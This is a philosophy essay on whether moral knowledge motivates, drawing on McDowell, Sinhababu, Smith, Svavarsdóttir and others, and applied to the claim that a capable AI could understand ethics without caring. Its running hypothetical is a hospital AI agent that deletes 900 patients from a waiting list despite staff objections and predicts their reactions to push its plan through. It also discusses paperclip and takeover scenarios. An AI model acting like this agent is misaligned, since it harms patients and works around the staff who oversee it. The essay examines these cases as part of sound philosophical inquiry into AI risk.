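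This sensitivity has to cover more than feelings, because a kind person must be able to tell when sparing someone's feelings would be wrong because it ignores somebody else's rights. A clerk who moved a weeping patient ahead of a sicker one would be soft-hearted but not kind in McDowell's sense. He concludes that nobody can fully have one virtue without having all of them.

### Why nobody can write it down

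A Humean can answer that perhaps the kind person accepts a general rule, such as "Help people who are in need", and sees that this person is in need. An unkind person can see that too. The Humean will say that accepting the rule is a desire, and that we call it knowledge only because we approve of it.

McDowell replies that there is no such rule. However carefully people wrote one, they would find cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong to them. A hospital might tell its clerks never to take patients off the list without asking them. But some patients have died, so the hospital adds an exception. Then a daughter rings to say that her father, who can no longer follow a conversation, always swore he would never have surgery. A clerk who handles this call well does so without looking up another exception.

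McDowell thinks the clerk can judge consistently without a rule, and that doubts about this come from a false picture of rules. He borrows an example from Wittgenstein in which a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil gets as far as 1,000 and continues 1,004, 1,008, convinced that he is doing the same as before. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fitted his understanding of the instruction as well as ours. According to McDowell, most of us continue the series the same way because we share a sense of what is similar to what, and we depend on that sense in arithmetic as much as in ethics. Children learn to be kind in the same way. Adults show them a few cases, say a little about each, and trust them to catch on.

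This doesn't yet set people apart from machines. Engineers train image classifiers on examples because nobody can write a rule for telling cats from dogs.

McDowell also needs to show that the unwritten knowledge isn't really a desire. He accepts that a belief and a standing concern can explain a single kind act. Wallace (1991), in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, gives the example of a driver who stops on the way home to help a stranger push a car out of a snowbank. The driver believes that the stranger needs help and cares about people who need it, which is all a Humean explanation requires. But if the driver were taking a badly injured friend to hospital, the same belief and concern could still explain stopping, even though stopping would be wrong.

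To explain why a good driver stops in one case and not in the other, we need to know which fact the driver sees as mattering. McDowell calls this seeing a fact as *salient*. He thinks it comes from the driver's whole conception of how to live, which we can describe only through how the driver sees particular cases. So there is no desire that we could identify separately and then add to a neutral view of the facts.

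Wallace doesn't find this compelling, and points out that people acquire such a character through training that shapes their long-term desires. It would be natural to conclude that the motivation comes from those desires. McDowell has shown that we can't state what a good person wants in a sentence, but people can have desires they can't state.

### Reasons that fall silent

Another objection is that two people could both see exactly what a situation requires, but only one of them might do it. The other would then lack something besides knowledge. McDowell denies that the two could see exactly the same thing, and uses Aristotle's distinction between virtue and self-control to explain why.

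Two soldiers both hold their ground, but one has to fight the urge to run and the other, the brave one, doesn't. McDowell suggests that the brave soldier values his life as much as anyone, but once he sees that he must stay, the danger no longer counts for him as a reason to leave. The requirement to stay has *silenced* it. If he were instead weighing the danger against the importance of the battle, it would be hard to see why he shouldn't feel some pull towards running, in proportion to the danger. In a passage from the 1978 paper, quoted in *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* (Haug, 2022), McDowell insists that virtue's demands aren't weighed at all, "not even on a scale which always tips on their side".

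The self-controlled soldier and the one who runs away both know, in a sense, that they should stay. But McDowell thinks a lively desire clouds their view of the situation, much as drink does in Aristotle's comparison. If they saw it clearly, that would be enough to motivate them to stay, and the desire would not stop them.

This makes the theory hard to refute. Whenever someone fails to act, McDowell can conclude that they didn't see clearly, just as a besire theorist can suppose that a faint motive remains.

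### Little's defence and the difference from besires

Little (1997), in *Virtue as knowledge*, defends the view against objections from the philosophy of mind. Little answers the direction-of-fit objection as defenders of besires do. Humeans also say that we can imagine someone who shares the virtuous person's view of a situation but has no motive to act, so the view and the motive must be separate. Little replies that a general theory of belief and desire can't settle whether this imaginary person really shares the view. That depends on what moral understanding involves, which is what the two sides disagree about.

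The theory shares some defences with the besire theory but differs about who must have the motive. A besire theorist says that anyone who judges deletion to be wrong has some motive against it, whereas McDowell says this only of someone who sees the situation as a virtuous person would. He can allow that Ruth sincerely believes she ought to visit her friend and still stays in bed, provided she no longer sees her friend's loneliness as she used to. So depression is less of a problem for his theory than for the besire theory. But it doesn't fit his explanation neatly, because he says that a competing desire clouds the view, and in her depression Ruth hardly wants anything. He would have to add that illness can cloud it too.

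The two theories also differ on whether other considerations can outweigh the motive. They can outweigh a besire, as they outweigh the staff's objections for the agent with λ at 500. But if that agent saw the patients as McDowell's virtuous person does, the length of the list wouldn't count in favour of deletion at all.

### Whether an outsider could learn the word "cruel"

McDowell's argument about moral words bears more directly on what a machine could learn. It concerns words such as "cruel", "kind" and "brave", which philosophers call *thick*. In *Thick Evaluation*, Kirchin (2017) introduces them by comparing two remarks about a woman called Maddy. Both express disapproval, but "Maddy is bad" tells us little else about her, while "Maddy is wicked" gives us a better idea of how she behaves.

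Many non-cognitivists think we can take such words apart. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* attributes this approach to Charles Stevenson and Richard Hare. On their analysis, calling an act cruel says that it has certain ordinary features, and expresses disapproval of it because of them. McDowell attacked this in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), with an argument that goes roughly as follows:

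1. Suppose that "cruel" picks out acts with some ordinary feature and adds the speaker's disapproval.
2. Then an outsider could learn to spot the feature and apply "cruel" to new cases as we do, without sharing our disapproval or even trying to make sense of it.
3. But the acts we call cruel may have no such feature in common. They include a beating, a week of silence, and an expensive present that reminds a friend how poor he is. We group them together because of how we care about what people do to one another.
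4. An outsider with no grasp of that concern would know which acts we had called cruel in the past, but not how to go on to new ones.
5. So we can't take the word apart in this way, and using it competently requires some grasp of the concern behind it.

Philosophers call the third claim *shapelessness*, because it says that cruel acts have no shape visible from outside our concerns. The claim must still allow that ordinary facts bear on cruelty. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) explains that most philosophers of ethics agree that two acts can't differ in value without also differing in some other way. So some pattern must connect the ordinary facts with cruelty, even if a description of it would never end. McDowell needs the claim that nobody could learn this pattern without understanding the concern, though an unusually powerful learner might be an exception.

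Roberts also thinks the argument fails as a general refutation of attempts to analyse the meaning of thick words into parts. For example, someone could say that an act is cruel if it is bad because of how it makes others suffer. This analysis doesn't give outsiders a list of features to look for, because they have to judge what is bad to decide which acts count. So a philosopher could accept that cruelty is shapeless and still analyse the meaning of "cruel" into parts.

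### An uncaring machine that gets the cases right

If McDowell is right, a machine with no grasp of our concerns should make mistakes in new kinds of cases. Suppose we train one on thousands of decisions about waiting lists, each labelled "fair" or "unfair", and it learns that removing people who haven't replied to letters is usually unfair. It might label it unfair to remove somebody who had the operation privately and forgot to write. A clerk who knows why we care about fairness would see that this case is different, because the person no longer needs the operation.

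A machine that makes no such mistakes need not care. McDowell requires outsiders only to make sense of a concern, not to share it, in order to use the word. In a note to *Virtue and Reason*, he allows that people can do this from outside if the way of thinking is close enough to their own. For example, a vegetarian can learn which steaks her friends will call overcooked. Language models apply moral words fairly well, and they learned them from the writing of people who do care and who often explain why. A machine could have learned to represent our concerns from these explanations without coming to share them.

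If a machine classified new cases accurately, that would therefore count against a strong version of the argument, on which only people who share a concern can apply the word to new cases. It would count against McDowell's own version only if we also knew that the machine had formed no conception of the concern.

Simon Blackburn replied to McDowell in 1981, accepting that cruel acts may be shapeless but denying that this is a problem for non-cognitivists. People's reactions are complicated, so we shouldn't be surprised if a group of people tend to react in the same way to various things but can't say what else those things have in common. For example, nobody has found a feature that all funny things share, and a person without a sense of humour would struggle to predict what makes the rest of us laugh, but we don't usually conclude that a sense of humour is a way of knowing facts. Roberts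 notes that Blackburn later went further, denying that there are any thick concepts and saying that there are only loaded words.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers from shapelessness that moral sensitivity must be knowledge. But it doesn't help the outsider, who will find "funny" as hard to apply to new cases as "cruel". Yudkowsky and Soares also compare morality with humour, but they assume a good enough predictor could overcome this difficulty.

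Suppose that one does. McDowell could still deny that it grasps the concept of cruelty, because he doesn't think the right answers are enough. He imagines a variation on Wittgenstein's example in which the pupil reaches 1,000 and correctly writes 1,002 and 1,004, but with a feeling of dissociation. It no longer seems to the pupil that he is going on in the same way, and habit appears to have taken over from reason.

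We can see more of what an imitator lacks by asking what it would count as a mistake. In a village where everyone enjoys watching bears dance, nobody calls the dancing cruel. A machine that aims to say what the villagers would say succeeds by not calling it cruel either. A villager who grasps the concept could realise that the dancing *is* cruel and that all the neighbours are wrong. A very good imitator might predict that somebody will say this one day, or even say it first. But the villager would retract the claim on learning that the bears don't suffer, whereas the imitator would retract it on learning that nobody was ever going to object.

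This is the difference between knowing how people use a word and making a moral judgement. It is hard to observe because people usually object to cruelty when they learn that an animal suffers, so the villager and the imitator will nearly always change their minds together.

### Hunger and kindness

Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, agrees with McDowell that kind people notice what others overlook, but thinks desire explains this. He compares a hungry person who sees ripe strawberries with a kind person who sees a pedestrian with a broken leg.

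A hungry person who sees strawberries and a kind person who sees an injured pedestrian both focus on one thing and ignore others. The hungry person thinks about how to buy the strawberries, the kind person thinks about how to call an ambulance, and neither notices whether the birds are singing. Both get impatient at delays, such as a slow queue or a phone that takes too long to start. The hungry person is more tempted if the strawberries are in plain view than if they are in a packet, and the kind person feels a stronger urge to help on hearing the pedestrian moan than on watching through a window that blocks the sound. A person who has just eaten might ignore the strawberries, and a callous person might ignore the pedestrian or think of robbing him.

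Kindness and hunger differ in some ways. The kind person is relieved if the pedestrian turns out to be an actor, whereas the hungry person is disappointed if the strawberries turn out to be fake. Sinhababu says this is because kindness is an aversion to suffering, and aversions are closely related to desires. Eating ends hunger, and nothing so simple ends kindness, but some desires also persist after they are satisfied, as when a chess player who has just won still wants to win.

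He also explains why nobody can write down what virtue requires. People have many moral desires, which often conflict. For the same reason, nobody can write rules for whom they find attractive or which foods taste good. A Humean could handle the case of the driver and the snowbank this way, by saying that the good driver is much more averse to a friend dying than to a stranger being stuck in the cold.

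McDowell thinks we can't understand everything a virtuous person cares about without some sense of how that person sees things. He expected a comparison with hunger and rejected it, because we can understand what hungry people want without looking at food as they do. He may be right, but Sinhababu could agree and still say that what we come to understand is a set of desires. Sinhababu's argument from simplicity would then apply again, and McDowell would have to show that there is something desires can't explain.

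### Whether anyone is that good

McDowell thinks silencing is an example. Sinhababu accepts that it happens but explains it differently. If there is a good party on an evening when he has to supervise an exam, he could go and leave the students with no exam to take. But he knows he won't, so he thinks of the party wistfully and never weighs it against supervising the exam. He would feel much the same about a party on another continent that he couldn't reach. On his account, we stop weighing options once we know we won't pursue them, whether distance or our own character prevents us.

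If so, bad people should experience silencing as well as good ones. Sinhababu recalls that when he ate meat, he knew that animals suffered for it and thought this was bad, but never weighed their suffering against the taste of sausage. Smokers can treat the risk of cancer the same way. This is a serious problem for the view that silencing reveals a special power of moral perception.

Other critics doubt that anybody is as untroubled as McDowell's virtuous person. Blackburn complained that this picture suggests a "god-like nature" that no human being has. Jeffrey Seidman described a shopkeeper who has struggled to save the business that supports his family and can now save it only by acting dishonestly. McDowell said that nothing we give up for the sake of virtue is a genuine loss. But if giving up the shop is not a genuine loss, it is hard to understand why the shopkeeper tried so hard to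 keep it.

*Virtuous Construal* (Vigani 2019) defends McDowell by limiting what silencing covers. Silencing happens only when virtue clearly requires something, and it affects only how a person decides what to do. The honest shopkeeper doesn't treat the loss of his shop as a reason to cheat, but he can still grieve for it and feel angry at the recession that ruined him. Vigani agrees that silencing isn't confined to good people, but thinks they are distinctive because they experience it reliably and in the right cases.

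To explain how it works, Vigani draws on research about how people interpret situations. For example, people who are very afraid of rejection tend to see it in ambiguous behaviour, and then believe they have reason to be hostile. She applies this to someone who sees a man drop a hundred-dollar bill:

| Character | How they see the dropped money | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | A chance to help | Return it without a struggle |
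| Self-controlled | A chance to help, and a chance to get richer | Return it after a struggle |
| Weak-willed | A chance to help, and a chance to get richer | Keep it after a struggle |
| Vicious | A chance to get richer | Keep it without a struggle |

The virtuous person knows that some people would pocket the money, but she doesn't think of taking other people's property as a way to get money. If someone suggested it, she would ask why she would do that. Vigani's account is psychologically plausible, but a Humean could accept nearly all of it. If desires direct attention, they could also lead one person to see a chance to help where another sees a chance to get richer.

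Haug argues that Vigani's defence is inconsistent. In an example he takes from Marcia Baron, a man arrives at an accident and has to leave his wife in pain while he saves a stranger's life. Vigani wants to say that the man can reasonably be upset about his wife. Haug thinks this is reasonable only if her pain is a real drawback of saving the stranger. If it is, then in his view McDowell has no good explanation of why it should count for nothing when the man decides what to do. Haug concludes that we must either accept McDowell's austere view in full or admit that virtue differs from self-control only in degree.

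Sinhababu's party example shows that someone can regret something without weighing it, so Vigani can answer people who find silencing psychologically odd. But Haug's objection is about what is a reason, and facts about what people weigh don't answer it. The husband might not even consider helping his wife first, although her pain is a reason to do so.

### What the hospital agent doesn't see

The hospital agent could list the 900 patients, their diagnoses and how long each has waited. A kind clerk with the same records would be struck that these people are waiting for a phone call that will never come if someone deletes their names. The agent has this information too, but it treats the fact that 900 is more than 100 as what matters.

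With λ set at 1,000, the agent would still be comparing scores, which the clerk never does, so it wouldn't see what the clerk sees. The programmers could come closer to silencing by removing deletion from the plans the agent considers, but they would need a rule about which deletions to exclude, and McDowell thinks no such rule would fit every case.

McDowell's theory also gives little support to the bridging premise. He thinks people get their moral sensitivity from their upbringing, and that someone who lacks it needn't be irrational. As Wallace explains, McDowell thinks such a person needs a change of character, which arguments won't provide. If that is true of people, we have no reason to expect a machine to acquire the sensitivity just by becoming better at reasoning. So McDowell could agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about what the machine would do, and deny only that it knew everything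 a good person knows.

The agent's predictions might not show what it lacks. It would probably misjudge unusual cases if it had learned only from past decisions about the list. But if it had learned from everything the staff had ever written and said, it might predict their reactions as well as the clerk could, even to cases that were new to all of them.

The agent's failure would be more likely to show in what it noticed without being asked. Suppose a patient writes that she missed two calls from the hospital because her husband had just died. The clerk reads this and rings her. If asked whether it would be cruel to remove her from the list for not answering, the agent would say yes. But nobody asks, and unless her letter affects its score, the agent records two missed calls and removes her name. Sinhababu would expect the same lapse, because he thinks attention follows desire. We therefore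 couldn't tell from the lapse whether the agent lacks knowledge or only a desire.

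## Whether the slogan begs the question against internalism

Internalists can object that anyone who says a machine knows what is right but doesn't care assumes, without showing, that it is possible to have moral knowledge without being motivated by it, which internalists deny. An argument begs the question if it rests on a premise that its opponents reject and gives them no separate reason to accept it. The argument for the slogan begs the question on only one of the three meanings of "knows".

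### One argument, three meanings of "knows"

With knowledge of wants, the argument goes like this:

1. A capable AI will have true beliefs about what people want and what they would object to.
2. These beliefs don't by themselves give an agent any motive to do what people want.
3. Nothing else in the AI gives it such a motive.
4. So a capable AI will know what people want and have no motive to do it.

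Internalists can accept the second premise, because a belief about what other people want isn't a moral judgement. C. L. Stevenson, one of the best-known internalists, even relied on it. He held that goodness has a kind of magnetism, so that anyone who recognises something as good is drawn towards it. Svavarsdóttir (2001) recalls that he used this idea against the theory that "good" means "approved of by most people", objecting that someone could know what most people approve of and be unaffected. His objection works only if someone can know what others want without being motivated by it.

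With knowledge of usage, the argument becomes:

1. A capable AI will be able to apply words like "wrong" and "cruel" to new cases as competent speakers do.
2. This ability doesn't by itself give an agent any motive to avoid what it calls wrong.
3. Nothing else in the AI gives it such a motive.
4. So a capable AI will know how to use moral words and have no motive to avoid what it calls wrong.

McDowell might doubt the first premise if the AI has no grasp of our concerns. But internalists can again accept the second premise, since they can say a person who uses moral words faultlessly but is never moved isn't making moral judgements. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith compares such a person to someone blind from birth who wears a machine that lets her feel, through her skin, how surfaces reflect light. She may name colours as reliably as anyone, but it is at least doubtful that she has our concept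 of red.

With moral judgement, the argument is different:

1. A capable AI will judge for itself that some acts are right and others wrong.
2. Such judgements don't by themselves give an agent any motive to act on them.
3. Nothing else in the AI gives it such a motive.
4. So a capable AI will judge acts to be wrong and have no motive to avoid them.

The second premise of this version is externalism, so anyone who offers the argument to an internalist begs the question unless they also argue for externalism.

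Writers on AI risk often move from the first version towards the third without saying so. Leonard Dung (2024) allows in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what it ought to do and at writing ethics papers, and still not care what it morally ought to do. An internalist will ask whether this machine makes moral judgements or is only very good at producing the sentences that express them.

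People who fear AI could avoid the complaint by keeping to the first version, because the hospital agent deletes 900 names whether or not we credit it with a moral judgement. But internalism still matters to the first version because of its third premise. If internalism and the bridging premise were both true, the AI's moral judgements would give it the motive that its knowledge of wants doesn't supply.

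### When people change their minds

Smith's main argument for internalism starts from the way people's motives change when their moral judgements change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Jones, who thinks abortion is wrong and sometimes joins the protest outside a clinic. Thomson argues with her and convinces her that abortion is permissible. We would then expect Jones to stop protesting. Smith says that motives change reliably in this way, at least in people who are good and strong-willed.

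Internalists can explain this easily. Jones no longer thinks abortion is wrong, so she has lost the motive that came with that judgement. Externalists have to find a separate desire that could combine with her new judgement to change what she does. A desire to prevent abortions can't explain the change, because it would have kept her outside the clinic. According to Smith, the only desire that fits is a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be.

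Smith thinks the externalist account gives good people the wrong motive. Suppose a man sits up all night with his feverish daughter. On this account, as Smith understands it, he wants to do what is right, believes sitting up with her is right, and therefore wants to sit up with her. But a good father wants his daughter to get better for her own sake. Smith calls it "a fetish or moral vice" to care in this basic way only about doing what is right.

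Externalists have several answers to Smith's charge of fetishism. David Copp points out that the father can want to do what is right and also love his daughter. He adds that a good person might be disposed to want each thing they judge to be right, without any general desire behind it. Svavarsdóttir accepts the general desire, which she calls the desire to be moral, and sees nothing wrong with it. She thinks it includes a concern for what is honest, fair and kind, and that it can lead to other desires that no longer depend on it. A man might start visiting a lonely neighbour because he thinks he should, and go on visiting because he has grown fond of her. *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* (Bosco 2025) challenges Smith's charge again.

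Caring about rightness as such also seems healthy in some cases. A clerk has one free slot in the operating theatre and two patients who could take it. She doesn't know which of them ought to have it, and worries about getting it wrong. Until she has decided, we can only describe her as wanting to do the right thing.

Smith's argument has less to do with the slogan's machines than it first seems to. He claims only that motives follow moral judgements in good and strong-willed people, and the slogan is about machines that nobody has managed to make good. An externalist can also accept his claim, and add that a machine with the desire to be moral would behave in the same way.

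### Patrick and Virginia

Externalists hold that moral judgements need not motivate us, but they can still explain why they usually do. Lenman's *The Externalist and the Amoralist* called David Brink's *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* the most significant recent defence of externalism. Brink follows Hume in appealing to sympathy. If nearly everyone feels some sympathy for others, nearly everyone will have some desire to do what morality requires. That would be a fact about human nature, not about moral judgement. On this account, we have no reason to expect moral judgements to motivate a machine unless its makers have given it something that plays the same role as sympathy.

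Brink argues against internalism on the grounds that we can imagine an amoralist. Internalists often reply that we only think we can, so Svavarsdóttir gave an example that describes only what an observer would see, which both sides could accept. In it, Virginia tries to persuade Patrick to help victims of political persecution. Patrick agrees that it would be right to help them but says he couldn't care less. He seems honest, strong-willed and able to discuss moral questions.

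An externalist will say that Patrick has made a moral judgement and isn't moved by it. Internalists have to rule this out. They may say that he hasn't really made the judgement or, as Wallace (2001) suggests in a commentary on the article, that he has a motive too faint for anyone to notice. Svavarsdóttir argues that the burden of proof is on them. Internalists owe us a reason for dismissing an explanation that seems to fit, just as an engineer would if she refused even to consider rust as the cause of a bridge's collapse. If they just say that moral judgements motivate by definition, they too beg the question, because that is what the two sides disagree about.

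In another commentary, Johnson (2001) objects that we don't judge theories by single cases. If internalism explains the general pattern of judgement and motivation better than externalism, internalists may look for some other explanation of Patrick. Svavarsdóttir agrees that the wider pattern matters, but says that it could only make the internalist explanation more plausible and wouldn't justify treating the externalist one as incoherent.

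Johnson also asks why Virginia keeps talking when she can see that Patrick has no desire to be moral. If moral considerations moved only people who had that desire, arguing with him would be pointless. Yet most of us would go on, describing the cruelty in more and more detail. Johnson concludes that we must think moral considerations can motivate people by themselves.

Svavarsdóttir answers that many of us give up on people like Patrick, and that those who don't may hope to reach him emotionally. This seems right. A description of torture could arouse pity in a man who has no interest in being moral, so Virginia can sensibly continue without thinking that his moral judgement must move him. Describing the patients' pain to the hospital agent would make much less sense, unless the agent were capable of something like pity.

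### Hare's inverted commas

R. M. Hare had another explanation of people who call an act wrong and don't care. He thought they use the word as if it were in inverted commas, to mean that other people call acts of that kind wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an unrepentant criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence and tells the judge, in a remorseful tone, that he knows what he did was "wrong". He is reporting the court's opinion without giving his own.

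Hare's explanation fits the hospital agent well. If the agent learned to say "Deleting the names would be wrong" by predicting what the staff would say, it may only be reporting their opinion. Hare could accept that such a machine has no motive to spare the names. He would say that it knows what people call wrong but hasn't yet called anything wrong itself.

The explanation fits Patrick less well. He doesn't seem to be quoting anybody, and Svavarsdóttir thinks we should accept the less natural reading, on which he is quoting, only if we have independent grounds for believing that moral judgement without motivation is impossible. That reading is even harder to accept if Patrick lives in a town where everyone else sees nothing wrong with eating meat. Suppose he has read the arguments, thinks his neighbours are mistaken, and answers their objections with some skill, but still orders a steak.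 He can't be reporting the local opinion, because he rejects it. Hare could say that he is reporting the views of the philosophers he has read, but then we could say the same about any vegetarian who learned the arguments from a book.

### Weaker kinds of internalism

Many internalists now defend something weaker than the strict view that a moral judgement always comes with a motive. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, describe how examples of depression, apathy and exhaustion led philosophers to add conditions. Some versions require that the person judging be rational or psychologically normal, and some require moral perceptiveness, in something like McDowell's sense.

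A machine might fail to meet any of these conditions. It is hard to say what would count as normal psychology in a machine, and an agent can plan very well without being rational in Smith's wider sense. As Dung points out, conditional internalists therefore can't conclude that a superintelligence which made moral judgements would be motivated by them. They can accept the second premise of the slogan's third version, since they agree that a moral judgement isn't enough for motivation unless the condition is met.

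Wallace describes two ways this could happen with Patrick. He might agree that helping is right and that this is a strong reason to help, but still have no inclination to do so, perhaps because he is depressed. He would then be irrational by his own standards. Or he might agree that helping is right but deny that this gives him any reason to help, which Wallace thinks is a better description of a moral cynic. Such a cynic understands what "right" means and follows his own conclusions. Wallace still thinks the cynic has deliberated badly, because he believes morality does give us reasons.

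Other internalists don't require motivation to accompany the judgement itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who believes she ought to work for the sick and the poor, and does so for twenty years before deciding that she has done enough. She still believes she ought to do the work, but the belief no longer moves her, although she isn't depressed or confused. *Deferred internalism* accommodates this case by requiring only that she be motivated or that some suitably connected moral judgements come with motivation. The judgements she made when she was younger meet the second condition.

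On some versions of deferred internalism, the judgements connected to motivation can belong to other people. Jon Tresan counts a belief as moral only if beliefs with that content motivate people in the believer's community. A member of the community could then make moral judgements without ever having been moved by one. The hospital agent learned its moral vocabulary from people who mostly do care about right and wrong. If this makes it part of their community, Tresan could say that it judges deletion wrong but has no motive to avoid it. The third version of the slogan therefore begs the question only against the stricter internalists.

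### How a superintelligence might have to be moral

Häggström's Moral Realism Tall Order shows how internalism could support the hope that a superintelligence would act morally. He set out the idea in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018) and named it in 2021. It holds that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent that knows them will act on them. If all three claims are true, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would find out that turning people into paperclips is wrong, and would stop. Dung discusses a version that replaces the third claim with ordinary internalism, which would give the machine at least some motive to stop.

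Philosophers take these claims seriously. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. On motivation they were almost evenly divided, with 41.18% for internalism and 44.80% for externalism. The survey didn't cover whether we can know moral truths, but Dung says scepticism about this plays only a minor part in current debates.

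If realism and internalism were independent, about 27% of these specialists would hold both. The true figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to be externalists. Many of the internalists presumably hold one of the weaker versions of internalism. The full combination is therefore a minority view, but not a fringe one.

Internalism might not save us even if it is true. Häggström points out that this depends on what the moral truths are. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the possibility that the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible. A machine that knew this and acted on it would rearrange all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains don't produce pleasure very efficiently, so it would take us apart too. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine would spare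 our galaxy and convert the rest of the accessible universe. But that would require us to choose the machine's values, which we couldn't do if all three claims were true.

Häggström is sceptical of the combination but thinks we should give it some probability. If it had a one in four chance of being true, and its truth would remove the danger completely, a 20% risk of catastrophe would fall to 15%. A contributor to the forum discussion *Superintelligence 9* leans towards a version of the view that moral beliefs motivate, but accepts that it is uncertain because there are decent objections to both internalism and moral realism.

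### What internalism doesn't predict

Dung grants strict internalism, the harder case for his argument, and still argues that it gives us no protection. Internalists can accept that a professor of moral philosophy could lecture brilliantly on duty without being at all inclined to act on it, but they deny that this professor makes genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that said killing is wrong and then, without hesitating, turned everyone into paperclips. Strict internalism allows for this possibility and implies only that the machine wasn't making a sincere moral judgement when it spoke, which Dung says "is not comforting."

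Björklund and colleagues report an analogy of Tresan's that clarifies the point. A planet must orbit a star, because we don't call anything a planet unless it does. But this rule about the word doesn't keep anything in orbit. If a passing star pulled the Earth away from the Sun, the Earth would stop being a planet. Similarly, a rule that only motivating states count as moral judgements doesn't make a machine's states motivate it.

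Some internalists would say that this trivialises their view. Besire theorists, for example, think that a besire moves us by its nature, which is more than a rule about which states to call moral judgements. But we can't infer from a theory of what besires are like which machines will ever have one.

Dung's answer doesn't show that Häggström's three claims could all be true while a superintelligence remained indifferent. If every superintelligence knew what was right, and nothing could know this without being motivated to do it, then every superintelligence would be motivated to do it. So anyone who accepts strict internalism and moral realism but still fears an indifferent machine has to reject the claim that intelligence is enough for moral knowledge. Dung gives them a reason to reject it. On internalist theories, the amoral professor lacks the right connection to motivation, and being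 cleverer wouldn't supply it. Internalism makes moral knowledge harder for a machine to acquire, because the machine would need a motive as well as the right answers.

### Yudkowsky's six ways out

Yudkowsky accepts that his thesis contradicts the view that what is right must by definition motivate anything that understands it. He calls this view *universalist moral internalism* and lists six ways of dealing with the conflict. It is more ambitious than ordinary internalism, which is about people's moral judgements and would apply even to mistaken ones.

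| Way out | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Insist that the description of the paperclip maximiser has a hidden flaw | Somebody has to find the flaw |
| Deny that the machine is intelligent | It may still be able to build a shell around a star to collect the star's energy |
| Deny that it truly understands what is right | It may still predict with extreme accuracy what people will say and think about right and wrong |
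| Reject the orthogonality thesis | The machine must have some defect that makes it less capable |
| Accept nihilism, the view that nothing is right or wrong | No moral argument is true, because none would persuade the machine |
| Give up universalist moral internalism | Something could understand what is right and be unmoved |

J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that objective values would have to be like Plato's Form of the Good, which gives anyone who knows it an overriding motive to pursue it. He found nothing like this in the world and concluded that there are no objective values. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have mostly rejected his account of what moral facts would have to be like. A realist can think that cruelty is objectively wrong without thinking that this fact would stop every possible mind from being cruel. Most philosophers can therefore deny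 that moral facts motivate everyone who knows them while giving up very little.

Yudkowsky describes the second and third as cases of "No True Scotsman". The name comes from a story about a man who claims that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge, hears of one who does, and replies that no *true* Scotsman would. Similarly, suppose somebody claims that anyone who understands what is right must be motivated to do it. If they then meet a machine that seems to understand and isn't motivated, they can reply that it doesn't *truly* understand.

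The charge that internalists commit the "no true Scotsman" fallacy is unfair to many of them. The man in that story changes what he means by "Scotsman" when he hears of the counterexample. Hare and Stevenson tied moral judgement to motivation decades before anyone described a paperclip maximiser, and they did so to explain how people use moral words. Internalists who apply the same standard to a machine are therefore not redefining moral judgement to avoid a counterexample.

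However, Yudkowsky also stipulates that the machine's lack of "true" understanding doesn't make it any worse at prediction and doesn't require any special twist in its design. If that is possible, an internalist may be right that the machine doesn't understand, but this won't make it any less dangerous. But the stipulation needs support, because someone who takes the fourth way out will say that a machine without moral understanding would make mistakes that a machine with moral understanding would avoid, and we can't refute them by describing a machine that makes none.

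### Whether predicting people takes moral judgement

The bridging premise is the most promising reply to the slogan, because it would turn internalism into a claim about what capable machines will do. Some people find it plausible just because cleverness and moral insight often seem to go together. In a short summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. But many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had little choice. All the scientists, whether they left or stayed, also had human feelings and a human upbringing, so their example can't show what intelligence alone would do.

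A better argument starts from the machine's need to predict us:

1. To carry out plans that affect people, a capable AI must predict how they will react.
2. To predict how people will react, it must grasp the moral truths that guide them.
3. Anything that grasps those truths has a motive to act on them.
4. So a capable AI whose plans affect people has a motive to treat them as morality requires.

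The first step is true of the hospital agent, which needs to know whether the staff will restore the names, but it isn't true of every machine. An AI wouldn't need to predict our reactions if we noticed its plan too late to interfere, or if it was so powerful that nothing we did would make a difference. These are some of the cases people fear most. But a machine would probably have to get through a period in which people could still stop it, and it would need to predict them well during that time.

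The second step is much weaker, because people are guided by what they *believe* to be right. Suppose the surgeons think that the sickest patients should go first, and the managers think that those who have waited longest should. To predict how a staff meeting will go, the agent has to know that each group will object to the other's proposal. If predicting an objection required sharing the moral judgement behind it, the agent would have to judge each policy to be both right and wrong. The prediction also doesn't depend on which side is correct, since both would make the same speeches even if both were mistaken. So knowing what people want is enough for the agent to make these predictions.

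Optimists can reply that this works for familiar disagreements but not for new questions. Someone can predict what total a good accountant will get for a long column of figures by adding up the column, and will then know the total as well as what the accountant thinks it is. If there are moral truths, and careful people tend to find them, the easiest way to predict what such people will conclude about a new question may be to work out the right answer. A machine forecasting moral opinion a century from now might have no better method.

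But the agent could do the reasoning without accepting the conclusion. A lawyer can work out how a foreign court will rule on a new kind of contract without believing that anyone ought to obey that country's laws. Similarly, the agent could start from what the staff care about, work out what follows for a new case, and conclude only that this is what they will say if they think carefully. It could do this even while vividly imagining their point of view. A chess player looking for her opponent's best move has to think for a while as if she wanted her own side to lose, but she goes on trying to win. If the agent predicted a kind nurse by imitating her whole way of thinking, the imitation would include her motives, but the agent would still use the result to plan its deletions.

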